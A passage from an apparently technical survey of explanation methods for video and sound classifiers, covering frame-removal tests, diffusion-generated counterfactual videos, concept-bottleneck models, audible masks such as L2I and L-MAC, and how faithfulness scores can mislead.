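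Replacing the middle frames of the clip with black ones makes them look essential, while blurring them makes them look almost irrelevant. Blurring removes the detail of the hands but leaves two pale shapes that still meet and part. Repeating a frame keeps the hands sharp but stops their movement. The resulting fall of 0.60 suggests that this model needs the movement, though the woman's unnatural freeze in mid-clap and jump to a new position could also have contributed. Black frames remove both detail and movement and add a sudden flash, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the large fall.

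Mänttäri and colleagues ran a version of this test on I3D, which treats time much like a third spatial dimension, and on a C-LSTM, which processes frames in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. They searched for a short set of frames that, when frozen, lowered the model's score as much as possible, and compared freezing those frames with playing them in reverse.

| Clip | Network | Original score | Frozen | Reversed |
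|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand-clapping | I3D | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| hand-clapping | C-LSTM | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| moving something up | I3D | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| turning the camera upwards | I3D | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Reversing a clap leaves I3D's score unchanged because a clap looks much the same backwards, but freezing it sharply lowers the score. Testing only reversal would therefore make these frames seem unimportant. The C-LSTM may still use movement even though its scores didn't change, because the search penalised long selections, and Mänttäri and colleagues found that it often selected too few frames to lower this network's score.

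Freezing a video can also exaggerate the role of motion. Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes a Video a Video*, tested a network called C3D on 16-frame clips. When they replaced each clip with one frame repeated 16 times, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics. Lost motion may not explain the whole drop, because a still video is unlike anything in C3D's training data and the repeated frame may miss the most informative moment. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a generator, without action labels, to create movement from a single frame, and picked the frame on which C3D was most confident. The drop in accuracy shrank to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics, although C3D still received no motion from the original clip. About 40% of the UCF101 classes, including walking a dog, lost almost no accuracy, but C3D still needed the original motion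 to recognize push-ups.

This result shows that most of the original drop came from the choice of filler and frame. C3D may still need motion, though, because the generator may have supplied the movement that usually goes with such a scene.

Newer methods use the difference between fillers deliberately. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) learns two masks for each video, one that blurs pixels to find evidence in appearance and one that replaces frames to find evidence in motion. *Kinematic Causal Attribution* (2026) makes a similar split for moving 3D point clouds. It compared a model trained to recognise a movement with one trained to recognise a shape, and attributed 83% of the importance of a moving arm to motion in the first model and 60% in the second. The difference is in the expected direction, but because even the shape model reached 60%, such a figure is far from proof that a model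 uses one cue alone. Training was also unstable, and only three of six runs produced a motion model that beat chance.

### Editing a video until the label changes

Removing parts of a video always leaves the model with a damaged one. A counterfactual video is complete and looks natural, but something different happens in it and the model gives it a different label. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) generates such videos with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. This diffusion model also takes a still picture as the first frame. Once the picture is fixed, the starting noise determines the rest of the video, so the method searches for noise that produces a counterfactual.

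The search has two stages. It first adjusts the noise until the generator roughly reproduces the original video. Then it continues from there, now with the classifier attached, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\sum_{k} y_{c,k}\log \hat y_k + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_S$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $k$, and $y_{c,k}$ is 1 for the target label and 0 for all others. The sum is therefore just the negative logarithm of the target's probability. If the target is "sad", it is about 3.9 when the classifier gives "sad" 2%, and 0.02 at 98%. The other term compares the overall colours of the new frames $\hat x_{c,n}$ with those of the original frames $x_{i,n}$:

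$$\mathcal{L}_S=\frac{1}{N_f C^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N_f}\big\lVert G(\hat x_{c,n})-G(x_{i,n})\big\rVert_F^2$$

$N_f$ is the number of frames, $C$ is the number of colour channels (3), and $G$ measures how strongly the colours occur together, but not where. An object can therefore move across the screen without penalty. The weight $\lambda$ is 100,000. A four-second video takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor.

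Wang and colleagues trained one classifier on each of three datasets. The flip rate is the share of edited videos that receive the target label.

| Dataset | Labels | Classifier's accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-Moving (synthetic) | 4 directions of movement | 100% | 97% |
| MEAD (faces) | 8 emotions | 98.9% | 99% |
| NTU RGB+D (people) | 60 actions | 54.2% | not reported |

The classifier labelled the face in one MEAD clip "angry" with 98% confidence, but labelled it "sad" in the altered version, where the expression was different. In an NTU clip of a man saluting, the altered version showed him raising both arms, and the label changed to "cheer". When Wang and colleagues skipped the first stage, the man also stepped to the right before raising his arms. The classifier was equally confident with or without the step, so the step was unnecessary, but a viewer could easily have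 mistaken it for part of the reason the label changed.

The most useful result came from asking for "kicking", which consistently produced edited videos of someone stepping backwards, with no kick. Wang and colleagues found many training videos in which one person kicks and another retreats to avoid the blow. They concluded that the classifier had learned to treat the retreat as the kick.

### Whether guidance by the classifier is enough

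Wang and colleagues argue that the explanation is faithful because the classifier alone guides the search. The argument has some merit. Some earlier image methods named the target class in the generator's prompt or relied on a second, more robust classifier, and either could influence the edit. Wang and colleagues do neither, and they use the same neutral prompt for every target. Anyone can also check the classifier's new label for the finished video.

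But many different edits can produce the same label. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to change a handwritten 9 until a classifier labelled it a 7. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original, another looked like a 9 with meaningless disturbances, and only the third resembled a real 7. The classifier was very confident about all three. The third method used a separate generator, and Altmeyer and colleagues point out that such an explanation no longer depends on the classifier alone. They propose measuring a counterfactual's average distance from sampled inputs that the classifier itself strongly associates with the target label.

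The same problem arises for video in a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who also attacked the emotion classifier with tiny changes to individual pixels, using no generator. Every attack succeeded, and the frames stayed almost identical to the originals, with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1, against 0.81 for the generated videos. So the classifier responds to noise that nobody would describe as sadness. The search returns a changed expression instead because the diffusion model is built to produce natural footage. Wang and colleagues dismiss the noise as uninformative, which is fair if the aim is to learn how the classifier responds to real faces. But a full account of what changes the classifier's output would have to include its sensitivity to this noise, which the edited face doesn't show.

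The generator also restricts the edits by starting every edited video with the original first frame, so the person, the clothes and the room largely stay the same. The method can therefore reveal that a classifier relies on a movement, but it is poorly suited to revealing that the classifier relies on a baseball field. The "kicking" result shows that a step backwards is enough for the label, but the classifier might recognise real kicks too, because a retreat may just have been easier for the generator to reach than a kick. The results also depend on choices made by Wang and colleagues. For two of the datasets, they tuned the generator on the classifier's own training videos. For the action classifier, they set the length of the first stage, which doesn't use the classifier, by hand, according to how different the two actions seemed.

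Shape-Moving provides the best evidence for the method. No single frame shows the direction of movement, so a classifier with perfect accuracy must be using motion. The edited videos do change the direction, but direction is the only cue in Shape-Moving. A harder test would make colour and direction both predict the label, train one classifier to use colour and another to use direction, and check whether the edits change colour for the first and direction for the second.

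### Building the concepts into the model

Lee and colleagues build the explanation into the model. Their system, DANCE, must make its prediction through a layer of concepts, each representing a motion, an object or a scene. Because DANCE is not a post-hoc method, it can't explain a classifier already in use.

A frozen video network turns the clip into a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$. DANCE computes a strength for each concept, $\mathbf{z}=W_C\,\mathbf{x}$, and then a score for each action, $W_A\,\mathbf{z}$. A concept's contribution to an action is its strength multiplied by its weight for that action. Lee and colleagues found the motion concepts by extracting the positions of people's joints from short stretches of the training videos and grouping similar sequences. The user sees each motion concept as a moving stick figure, with no clothes or background. They got the object and scene concepts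 by asking the language model GPT-4o what usually appears with each action and where the action happens. A model that matches videos with text then estimated how well each object or scene concept fits each training video.

| Dataset | Same network without concepts | DANCE |
|---|---|---|
| KTH | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| Penn Action | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| HAA-100 | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| UCF-101 | 88.4% | 87.5% |

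The loss of accuracy is small, and there is none on two datasets. In return, a user can see what kind of evidence the model used. For a bench press, the leading concepts were a lowering movement, a lifting movement and a bench. When DANCE mistook a cricket shot for a table tennis shot, the scene concept "table tennis club" accounted for most of the error, and switching it off corrected the answer. When Lee and colleagues reversed a video of someone bowing, the label changed to "burpee" and the leading concepts became movements like standing up.

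They also examined the weights on a version of UCF-101 with altered backgrounds. In videos of volleyball spiking, DANCE detected a relevant movement but gave it a weight of 0. Raising that weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes and caused one new mistake. The original training had evidently let the model rely on the setting.

These edits are strong evidence of output dependence, because the labels come only from the concepts. It is less certain that each concept detects what its name suggests. Every concept, including the motions, is computed from the same list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, which mixes movement with background, so a "bat swing" concept could in principle respond to a baseball field. The volleyball result is some evidence against this, since that motion concept still helped after the background had changed, although it might be responding to the look of the players. Lee and colleagues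 also cite a user study as evidence that DANCE's explanations are more faithful than earlier ones. More than 70% of the responses favoured DANCE, but participants were asked which explanation better helped people understand the prediction, and their answers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Videos from a language model's scores

Many current systems describe a video in words instead of choosing from a list of actions. They produce a caption piece by piece, scoring every possible next word. Stergiou's *TRANSPORTER* (CVPR 2026) turns changes in those scores into changes in a generated video. For a change from "walk" to "run", for example, the system generates a video of a person speeding up.

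It works with pairs of captions that differ in one attribute, such as a red and a blue bowling ball. Write $G(c)$ for the step that a video generator takes towards a finished video under caption $c$. The difference between the two captions is $\Delta v = G(c^+)-G(c^-)$. TRANSPORTER learns a vector $q$ that reproduces this difference when added to the original caption, by minimising

$$\big\lVert G(c^-)+\varphi\,\Delta v - G(c^-+\varphi q)\big\rVert^2$$

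The number $\varphi$ measures how much the word scores from the model under study differ between the two captions, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Another network translates between the generator's internal representation and the model's, so the model can score the generated material. After training, the user can set $\varphi$ by hand.

The generator therefore determines the direction of the edit, and the explained model controls only its strength during training. If that model associated "blue" with something other than colour, the generator would still make the ball blue. Stergiou observes that a spray bottle gradually appears as a hand changes from wiping a car to spraying it, and takes this to show how such models tie objects to actions, but it could equally show how the generator ties them.

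Stergiou tested TRANSPORTER on VideoLLaMA 3, Gemma 3 and Phi 4 MM. Its videos were far more realistic than those from earlier methods, which often produced abstract shapes, and they matched the target captions about twice as well. Neither realism nor caption match tests faithfulness. One could test it by training two models to associate the same word with different visual content and checking whether TRANSPORTER generates different videos for each model.

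### Who names the difference

An edited video contains no words, so viewers have to interpret the changes themselves. Wang and colleagues had to notice that people were stepping backwards, decide that this mattered more than the other changes, call it a retreat and look for retreats in the training data. The video in which an angry face becomes sad is harder to interpret. The mouth and eyebrows both move, so one viewer might point to the mouth and another to the eyebrows, and the video supports both readings.

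Other methods provide the names in advance. *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (2018) generates statements that a clip shows one action rather than another, such as a pole vault rather than a long jump, because certain attributes are present in certain regions. For still images, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, guide the edit with a set of human-readable concepts, so the change is labelled. In TRANSPORTER, the user supplies the pair of words. With a fixed vocabulary, the viewer has less to guess, but the explanation can only express what the vocabulary's designers thought of, and few would have included "steps back to dodge a kick" in a list of reasons for the label "kicking".

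DANCE lies in between, using words for objects and scenes and stick figures for motions. Lee and colleagues chose stick figures because people find movements hard to put into words. Participants rated how well each format matched the videos, giving the figures 4.3 out of 5 and phrases written by GPT-4o 2.3. Viewers still have to recognise which movement a figure shows, such as lifting a weight.

A viewer's name for what a classifier detects is a hypothesis that new footage can test. For the "kicking" classifier, someone could film people stepping back when nobody kicks, and people kicking when nobody steps back, then compare the labels the classifier assigns.

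## Sound classifiers: explanations that can be heard

An altered video at least shows viewers a change they can try to name. Explanations of sound classifiers, which assign labels such as "dog" or "siren" to recordings, often don't do even that. The input is usually a spectrogram, a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency rises from bottom to top, and brightness shows the strength of each frequency at each moment. A bark appears as a short stack of bright bands, and a ventilation fan appears as a continuous stripe near the bottom.

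Methods that draw heat maps over photographs also work on spectrograms, but the results are harder to interpret because few people can tell a bark from a cough by looking at a highlighted patch. The patch can also be ambiguous, because overlapping sounds, such as a bark and a passing car, add together in a spectrogram, whereas a dog in a photograph hides whatever is behind it.

One way to explain a sound classifier's output is to play the highlighted part of the input aloud. *AudioMNIST* (2018) reports a user study in which audible explanations of a spoken-digit classifier were easier to interpret than visual ones. Two other early methods, SLIME and AudioLIME, adapted LIME to sound. SLIME cuts the spectrogram into blocks of time or frequency, which rarely isolate a single sound, and AudioLIME needs recordings made up of known sources, such as the instruments in a song. According to *Bridging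 Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), most audio methods still identify parts or features of the input without explaining what the network's internal layers encode.

### Splitting a recording into components

Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, wanted explanations made of recognisable sounds. If a classifier in a house reports an alarm, the user should hear the alarm without the barking dog and the crying baby. Their method, L2I, relies on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a spectrogram $X$ by the product of two smaller tables of numbers:

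$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ is a component, a fixed pattern of strengths across the frequencies. The matching row of $H$ is the component's activation, which gives its strength at each moment. Neither table contains negative numbers, so components can add but not cancel out, and they tend to correspond to parts of the sound.

An invented recording with three frequency bands (low, middle and high) and four moments shows how this works:

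$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\1&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&2&0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4&4&4\\1&3&1&3\\0&6&0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component is a continuous low hum, and the second is a high beep at the second and fourth moments. To play the beep alone, L2I assigns it a share of each cell in proportion to its contribution. In the middle band at the second moment, the beep contributes 2 of the 3 units, so it receives two thirds of what the real spectrogram contains there. Turning the result back into sound also requires the phase, which describes how the waves line up in time. L2I takes the phase from the original recording.

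Parekh and colleagues first learned a dictionary $W$ of 80 or 100 components from the training recordings and fixed it. They then trained an interpreter, a network that takes the outputs of the classifier's last three convolutional blocks and produces activations $H_I(x)$ for the recording $x$. A small extra network averages each activation over time, giving more weight to some moments than others, and predicts the classifier's output from these averages with a single linear layer. The classifier stays frozen while training minimises

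$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{FID}}+\alpha\,\lVert X-WH_I(x)\rVert_2^2+\beta\,\lVert H_I(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the extra network's prediction matches the classifier's. The second is small when the activations and the dictionary together rebuild the recording. The third keeps most activations near zero, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the three terms.

To explain a label $c$, L2I multiplies each component's average activation $z_k$ by its weight $\theta_{c,k}$ in the linear layer, and divides by the largest such product:

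$$r_k=\frac{z_k\,\theta_{c,k}}{\max_l|z_l\,\theta_{c,l}|}$$

Suppose the averages are 1.0 for the hum and 1.6 for the beep, and their weights for "alarm" are 0.2 and 2.0. The products are 0.2 and 3.2, so the relevance is about 0.06 for the hum and 1 for the beep. With a threshold of 0.1, the user hears only the beep.

### How well the components explain the classifier

The relevance scores come from the imitation's linear layer, so they describe the classifier only if the imitation is good. Parekh and colleagues tested this on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes. The classifier was 82.5% accurate, and the imitation's top label matched the classifier's in 65.7% of recordings. In the other third or so, the explanation came from a model that gave a different label from the classifier's.

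The extra network can match the classifier's label for different reasons. The activations must rebuild the whole recording, so they include a bark whether or not the classifier used it. The extra network could then learn to associate barks with the output "dog", even if the classifier relied on something else that usually accompanies barking. This is less likely than with a rationalisation, because the interpreter takes the classifier's internal layers as input, but the training doesn't rule it out.

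Parekh and colleagues therefore also removed the relevant components from each recording and measured the fall in the classifier's probability for its label. The median fall was 0.113 with a relevance threshold of 0.1, and 0.002 with a threshold of 0.9, which removes far fewer components. Removing the same number of components as at the 0.1 threshold, but choosing them at random, caused a fall of less than 0.0001. The comparison favours L2I, but the baseline is weak because most of the 100 components are nearly silent in any one recording, so removing them changes little. A better baseline would remove components of equal loudness. The fall of 0.113 is also modest for an explanation that is supposed to contain the main evidence, although the classifier may have had other evidence to use. Parekh and colleagues add that removal can leave artefacts with unpredictable effects.

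In a user study, 15 people rated how well explanations from L2I and SLIME matched the named sound in street recordings from New York. They preferred L2I for music, dogs and alert signals, preferred SLIME for machinery impacts, and had no clear preference for the other classes. Parekh and colleagues treat these ratings as evidence that the explanations are understandable, and say faithfulness needs a separate test.

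### Learning which part to keep

*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) uses neither the dictionary nor the imitation. Its method, L-MAC, trains a decoder that takes the classifier's four deepest layers as input and outputs a mask $M$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every cell of the spectrogram. Multiplying the spectrogram by the mask keeps the part that the user hears. Many classifiers use a mel-spectrogram, which compresses the frequency scale and cannot be turned back into sound exactly. L-MAC therefore masks an ordinary spectrogram and recomputes the classifier's input from the result.

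With $f$ for the frozen classifier and $y$ for the label it gave the full recording, the decoder learns to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}\big(f(M\odot X),y\big)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\big(f((1-M)\odot X),y\big)+R(M)$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ term is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of $y$. The first is small when the classifier still gives its original label to the kept part. The second is subtracted, so the objective falls when the classifier no longer gives that label to the removed part. $R(M)$ penalises large masks.

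For example, suppose both weights are 1 and we ignore $R$. If the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.90 on the part the mask keeps and 0.05 on the part it removes, the mask scores 0.11 − 3.00 = −2.89. If those probabilities are 0.50 and 0.60, the mask scores 0.69 − 0.51 = 0.18, which is much worse. The label $y$ is the classifier's own decision, right or wrong, so unlike the explainers trained on human sentences, L-MAC also trains on the classifier's mistakes.

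Paissan and colleagues used five measures of faithfulness, which the table applies to two invented clips. For the first clip, the classifier gives its label a score of 0.80 on the full clip, 0.90 on the kept part and 0.30 on the removed part. The scores for the second clip are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.50. In both cases, the classifier's top label is the same on the kept part as on the full clip.

| Measure | Definition | Better | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Average |
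|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness on spectra (FF) | full score minus score on the removed part | higher | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average increase (AI) | share of clips that score higher on the kept part than in full | higher | yes | no | 50% |
| Average drop (AD) | loss of score on the kept part, as a share of the full score | lower | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Average gain (AG) | rise in score on the kept part, as a share of the possible rise | higher | 50% | 0% | 25% |
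| Input fidelity (Fid-In) | share of clips whose top label is the same on the kept part | higher | yes | yes | 1.00 |

FF is the same measure as comprehensiveness in a removal test, and the other four are versions of sufficiency. Two more measures, sparseness and complexity, describe how concentrated a mask is without using the classifier's response to it.

The most informative results come from ESC-50 recordings mixed with speech, because Paissan and colleagues included a mask that simply keeps everything.

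| Method | AI | AD | AG | FF | Fid-In | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MAC | 70.8% | 2.7% | 39.6% | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 20.4% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| L2I | 1.8% | 29.5% | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SHAP | 0.0% | 26.1% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| keep everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A mask that keeps the entire recording explains nothing, yet it has the best possible AD and Fid-In and the highest FF in the table. These three measures are therefore meaningful only alongside the size of the mask. L-MAC does well on that comparison because removing the small part it selects lowers the score almost as much as removing the entire recording. Paissan and colleagues infer that the rest matters little to the classifier.

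L-MAC's lead was smaller on another dataset, UrbanSound8K. When the recordings also contained speech, Grad-CAM had a lower average drop than L-MAC (7.2% against 9.9%) and a higher input fidelity (0.91 against 0.86), though its masks were more than twice as large.

Fifteen people also listened to nine recordings and rated each method's explanations from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class. They knew the class and were asked to consider audio quality too. On four recordings from the L2I website, L-MAC averaged 59.1 and L2I 55.1. On five new mixtures of two sounds, L-MAC averaged 64.0 and L2I 50.8.

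Fine-tuning raised L-MAC's ratings to 63.7 and 67.2 by rewarding masks whose output resembled the clean source sound, when the mask already roughly matched that sound. But it also reduced the average increase on mixed recordings from 60.6% to 45.9% and raised the average drop from 4.8% to 8.1%. Fine-tuning moved the explanations towards what listeners expected and away from what best preserved the classifier's decision. For example, a classifier may need only the sharp start of a bark, while a listener prefers the whole bark.

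### When the score is also the training objective

L-MAC's training rewards confidence on the kept part and loss of confidence on the removed part. AI, AD, AG and Fid-In all measure the first in some way, and FF measures the second. Grad-CAM and SHAP are not trained this way. Much of L-MAC's lead may therefore show only that its training worked, as with the gradient similarity that Wu and Mooney reported after optimising for it.

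The scores are still informative because Paissan and colleagues computed them with the classifier itself, on recordings that the decoder had not trained on. A high Fid-In means that the classifier gives the same label when it receives only the kept part. Training the decoder for this is sensible if the goal is to find a small part of a recording that is enough for the label. But a high score does not by itself show that the classifier relied on that part when it received the full recording.

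*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly that step can fail. It examined L2X, which jointly trains a selector that chooses important pixels and a predictor that receives only those pixels. On handwritten digits, L2X was 96% accurate with one pixel per image, even though one pixel cannot show a digit. The selector had classified the image itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. For example, it could choose a pixel in one corner for a 3 and in another corner for a 7.

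L-MAC's classifier is frozen, so it cannot learn a code of this kind. But masked recordings are unlike the classifier's training data, and the decoder may learn which mask shapes make the classifier confident regardless of the sound underneath. For example, white noise contains every frequency at every moment, so a mask could in principle keep only the parts that form the outline of a bark.

When Paissan and colleagues added white noise to ESC-50, the classifier was only 38.6% accurate, yet L-MAC's masks raised its confidence in its predicted label for 83.6% of recordings. The masks therefore raised its confidence in a wrong label for at least 45% of recordings. They may have isolated the sounds that misled the classifier, as a good explanation of a mistake should, or they may have created the evidence by filtering the noise. These scores are not enough to tell which.

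Paissan and colleagues ran two checks that are further from the training objective. In one, they removed the cells that L-MAC ranked highest and trained a new classifier on what remained. Its accuracy fell faster than with random removal, so the masks cover parts that carry information about the class. This is evidence about the recordings more than about the original classifier. Jethani and colleagues also warn that retraining can miss a code, because the new model can learn it too. They propose scoring explanations with a model trained on randomly masked inputs, since random masks contain no code to learn, but this also replaces the model under study.

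The second check scrambled the classifier's weights to test whether the explanations would change. L-MAC's masks changed, but Grad-CAM's maps barely did, although Grad-CAM had passed the same test on images. L-MAC was very likely to pass, because its decoder takes the classifier's internal layers as input and had never been trained on scrambled ones.

Besides using masking scores, researchers can compare explanations with human annotations of when each sound occurs. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) do this in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* and report nearly perfect agreement in some cases. The annotations are a reasonable proxy when the classifier relies on the sound itself, but a faithful explanation will score badly if the classifier relies on the background.

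In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) planted a misleading cue in a dataset by adding high-frequency noise to every recording of unhealthy chickens. They then compared CoughLIME, AudioLIME, L2I and a later version of L-MAC, all of which produce audible explanations. CoughLIME had the best average increase and gain but the worst average drop, and AudioLIME had the reverse. None of these scores measures whether an explanation plays back chicken sounds or the planted noise.

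Madabushi and colleagues propose a reliability score that favours brief parts of a recording on which several classifiers agree. CoughLIME scored highest, though they note that it often highlighted brief sounds instead of the continuous noise. If the classifier relied on the noise, CoughLIME scored well for explanations that were plausible but wrong. To guard against this, they also require that removing the highlighted part lowers the classifier's confidence. CoughLIME did worst on this test, with a fall of 0.15 against 0.92 for AudioLIME. A more direct test of faithfulness would measure how much of each explanation lies in the frequencies of the planted noise. *Listening with Attention* (2026) applies insertion and deletion tests to speech recognition and rightly treats the results as proxy evidence.

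### Linking part of a sound to a phrase

L-MAC explains only the classes its classifier was trained on. A zero-shot classifier has no fixed classes, because the user supplies the possible labels as text. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) adapts L-MAC to one such model, CLAP. CLAP turns a recording into a list of numbers $a$ and a phrase into another list $t$, and is trained to make the product $t^\top a$ large when the recording and phrase belong together. It classifies a recording by comparing it with phrases such as "this is the sound of cat" and picking the one with the largest product.

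The adapted method, LMAC-ZS, gives its decoder both the recording's internal representation $h_j$ and the phrase $t_i$, so the same recording can have a different mask for each phrase. If $C_{i,j}$ is the original similarity between phrase $i$ and recording $j$, and $f$ is now CLAP's audio encoder, the training objective is

$$\sum_{i,j}\big\lVert C_{i,j}-t_i^\top f\big(M(t_i,h_j)\odot X_j\big)\big\rVert+\lambda_1\lVert M(t_i,h_j)\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_i D(X_i)$$

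The first term penalises any change that masking makes to a recording's similarity to the phrase, whether that similarity was high or low. The second penalises large masks. Suppose a recording of a cat has a similarity of 0.70 to "cat" and 0.05 to "glass breaking", and silence has a similarity of 0.04 to both. For "cat", the mask must keep enough of the miaow to hold the similarity near 0.70. For "glass breaking", an empty mask changes the similarity by only 0.01, so the second term outweighs the first and the user hears nothing.

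The last term, $D$, compares masks for different phrases on the same recording:

$$D(X_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\Big\lVert t_i^\top t_j-f\big(X_i\odot M(t_i,h_i)\big)^{\!\top} f\big(X_i\odot M(t_j,h_i)\big)\Big\rVert$$

$D$ is small when the two masked recordings are as similar as the two phrases are. This stops the decoder from producing one mask for everything, but it could also reduce faithfulness. If CLAP responds to the same rumble for both "thunder" and "lorry", the masks should be identical, but $D$ will push them apart to match the difference in meaning between the words.

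Paissan and colleagues trained LMAC-ZS on the data used for CLAP and tested it on ESC-50, without fine-tuning on that dataset. The table shows results for masks that produce audible explanations.

| Method | AI | AD | AG | FF | Fid-In | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMAC-ZS | 43.4% | 4.3% | 10.6% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
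| Grad-CAM | 20.3% | 23.8% | 7.8% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.0% | 32.8% | 2.9% | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.0001 |

LMAC-ZS scores best on the four measures that concern the kept part, which its training comes close to optimising. FF is almost the same for every method, including SmoothGrad, whose masks select almost nothing. Removing almost nothing should not lower a probability by 0.78, so most of the drop probably comes from a side effect of processing the remaining sound.

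FF does separate the methods when the mask applies directly to CLAP's input, though this gives no audible result. SmoothGrad then scores 0.02, Grad-CAM++ 0.50 and LMAC-ZS 0.51. Unlike L-MAC, LMAC-ZS has no training term for the removed part, and its lead over Grad-CAM++ almost disappears on this measure, though its masks are half the size. With speech mixed into the recordings, Grad-CAM++ did better than LMAC-ZS on all four measures of the kept part, again with much larger masks.

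The clearest advantage of LMAC-ZS is that its masks change with the phrase. For a recording of a cat, the prompt "glass breaking" produced an empty mask, while Grad-CAM++ highlighted the same region as for "cat". Across many pairs of recordings and phrases, LMAC-ZS masks shrank as the similarity between recording and phrase fell, while Grad-CAM++ masks did not. The training objective should produce this behavior, but it is also useful, because an explanation that stays the same for every label cannot explain any of them.

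When a mask links a region of sound to a phrase, the phrase names the model's output rather than the evidence in that region, so the link is not a semantic justification such as "cat, because of this miaow", though it can look like one. If CLAP had learned to recognise cats by the echo of a small room, a faithful mask would keep the echo under the heading "cat", and the listener would have to notice that no cat was audible. If a more descriptive prompt, such as "a high-pitched cry", selected the same region, that would show that CLAP associates the region with those words, but not that the association contributed to the label, because CLAP compares the recording only with the phrases on its list.

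### Changing the explanation without changing the label

Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, tested whether slight changes to a recording could alter its attribution while the label stayed the same. They studied three detectors of synthetic music, the convolutional network VGGish and the attention-based AST and SpecTTTra. They computed attributions with Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the input. For 100 recordings, they measured how similar the attribution maps were overall before and after the changes, and how much their ten most important regions overlapped.

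The average maps became visibly more diffuse while the labels stayed the same. AST's maps were the easiest to alter and SpecTTTra's the hardest. Kitłowski and colleagues rank the models but don't report the average shift in the maps, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

One version of the changes was meant to stay below the threshold of hearing. Its median score on ViSQOL, an automatic measure of audio quality that runs from 1 to 5, was between 4.15 and 4.89, depending on the detector. These scores suggest that the changes were hard to hear, but the study didn't test this with human listeners.

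Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that the explanations are fragile and that auditors should not rely on attribution maps alone. But a model can give the same label for different reasons. A detector might call a song synthetic because of both an unnatural shimmer in the cymbals and missing breaths in the singing. A slight change to the audio might hide the shimmer from the detector, so that it gives the same label because of the missing breaths alone. The map should then shift from the cymbals to the voice, even though the label hasn't changed.

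A removal test could help distinguish these possibilities. It would involve removing the cymbals from both the original and the altered song and comparing how far the detector's score falls. If the score falls equally in both but the map has moved, the map is fragile. If the score falls only in the original, the detector's reasons have changed. Kitłowski and colleagues measured the maps, the labels and the sound quality, but did not run this test. Fragility is the more likely explanation for at least part of the effect, because they searched specifically for changes that would move the map, but such a search could also find inputs on which the detector switches cues.

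In both cases, someone who can slightly alter a recording may be able to influence which part of it an auditor examines, without changing the detector's decision. The study did not test L2I or L-MAC, whose explanations also depend on the classifier's internal layers and might be just as easy to alter. An auditor could at least run the classifier on the part that L-MAC plays back and reject the explanation if the label changes.

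## Putting attribution scores into words

A person who hears the part of a recording that L-MAC kept still has to identify and describe the sound. Many recent systems use a language model for this step. An attribution method scores the parts of the input, and the language model turns the scores into a few sentences. The language model usually receives the scores and some background on the input, but nothing about the inner workings of the model that made the decision.

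### Where errors enter

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "fishing boat" with a score of 0.90, and the score for that label falls to 0.15 when the whole photograph is blurred. The table shows what an attribution method and an image captioner might pass to the narrator. The example is invented, so the table can also show how much each region really contributed, which nobody would know in practice.

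| Region | What it shows | Name given to the narrator | Attribution score | Real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | gulls | birds | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| centre | a heap of nets | rope | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| bottom | water | water | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The narrator writes: "The model recognised a fishing boat from the rope on its deck, the surrounding water and the crew hauling in their catch." This sentence contains three kinds of error. The attribution method overrated the nets and underrated the gulls, so the sentence leaves out the gulls, which were the main evidence. The captioner mislabelled the nets as rope. The narrator added a crew, which appears in neither the table nor the photograph, because fishing boats usually have one.

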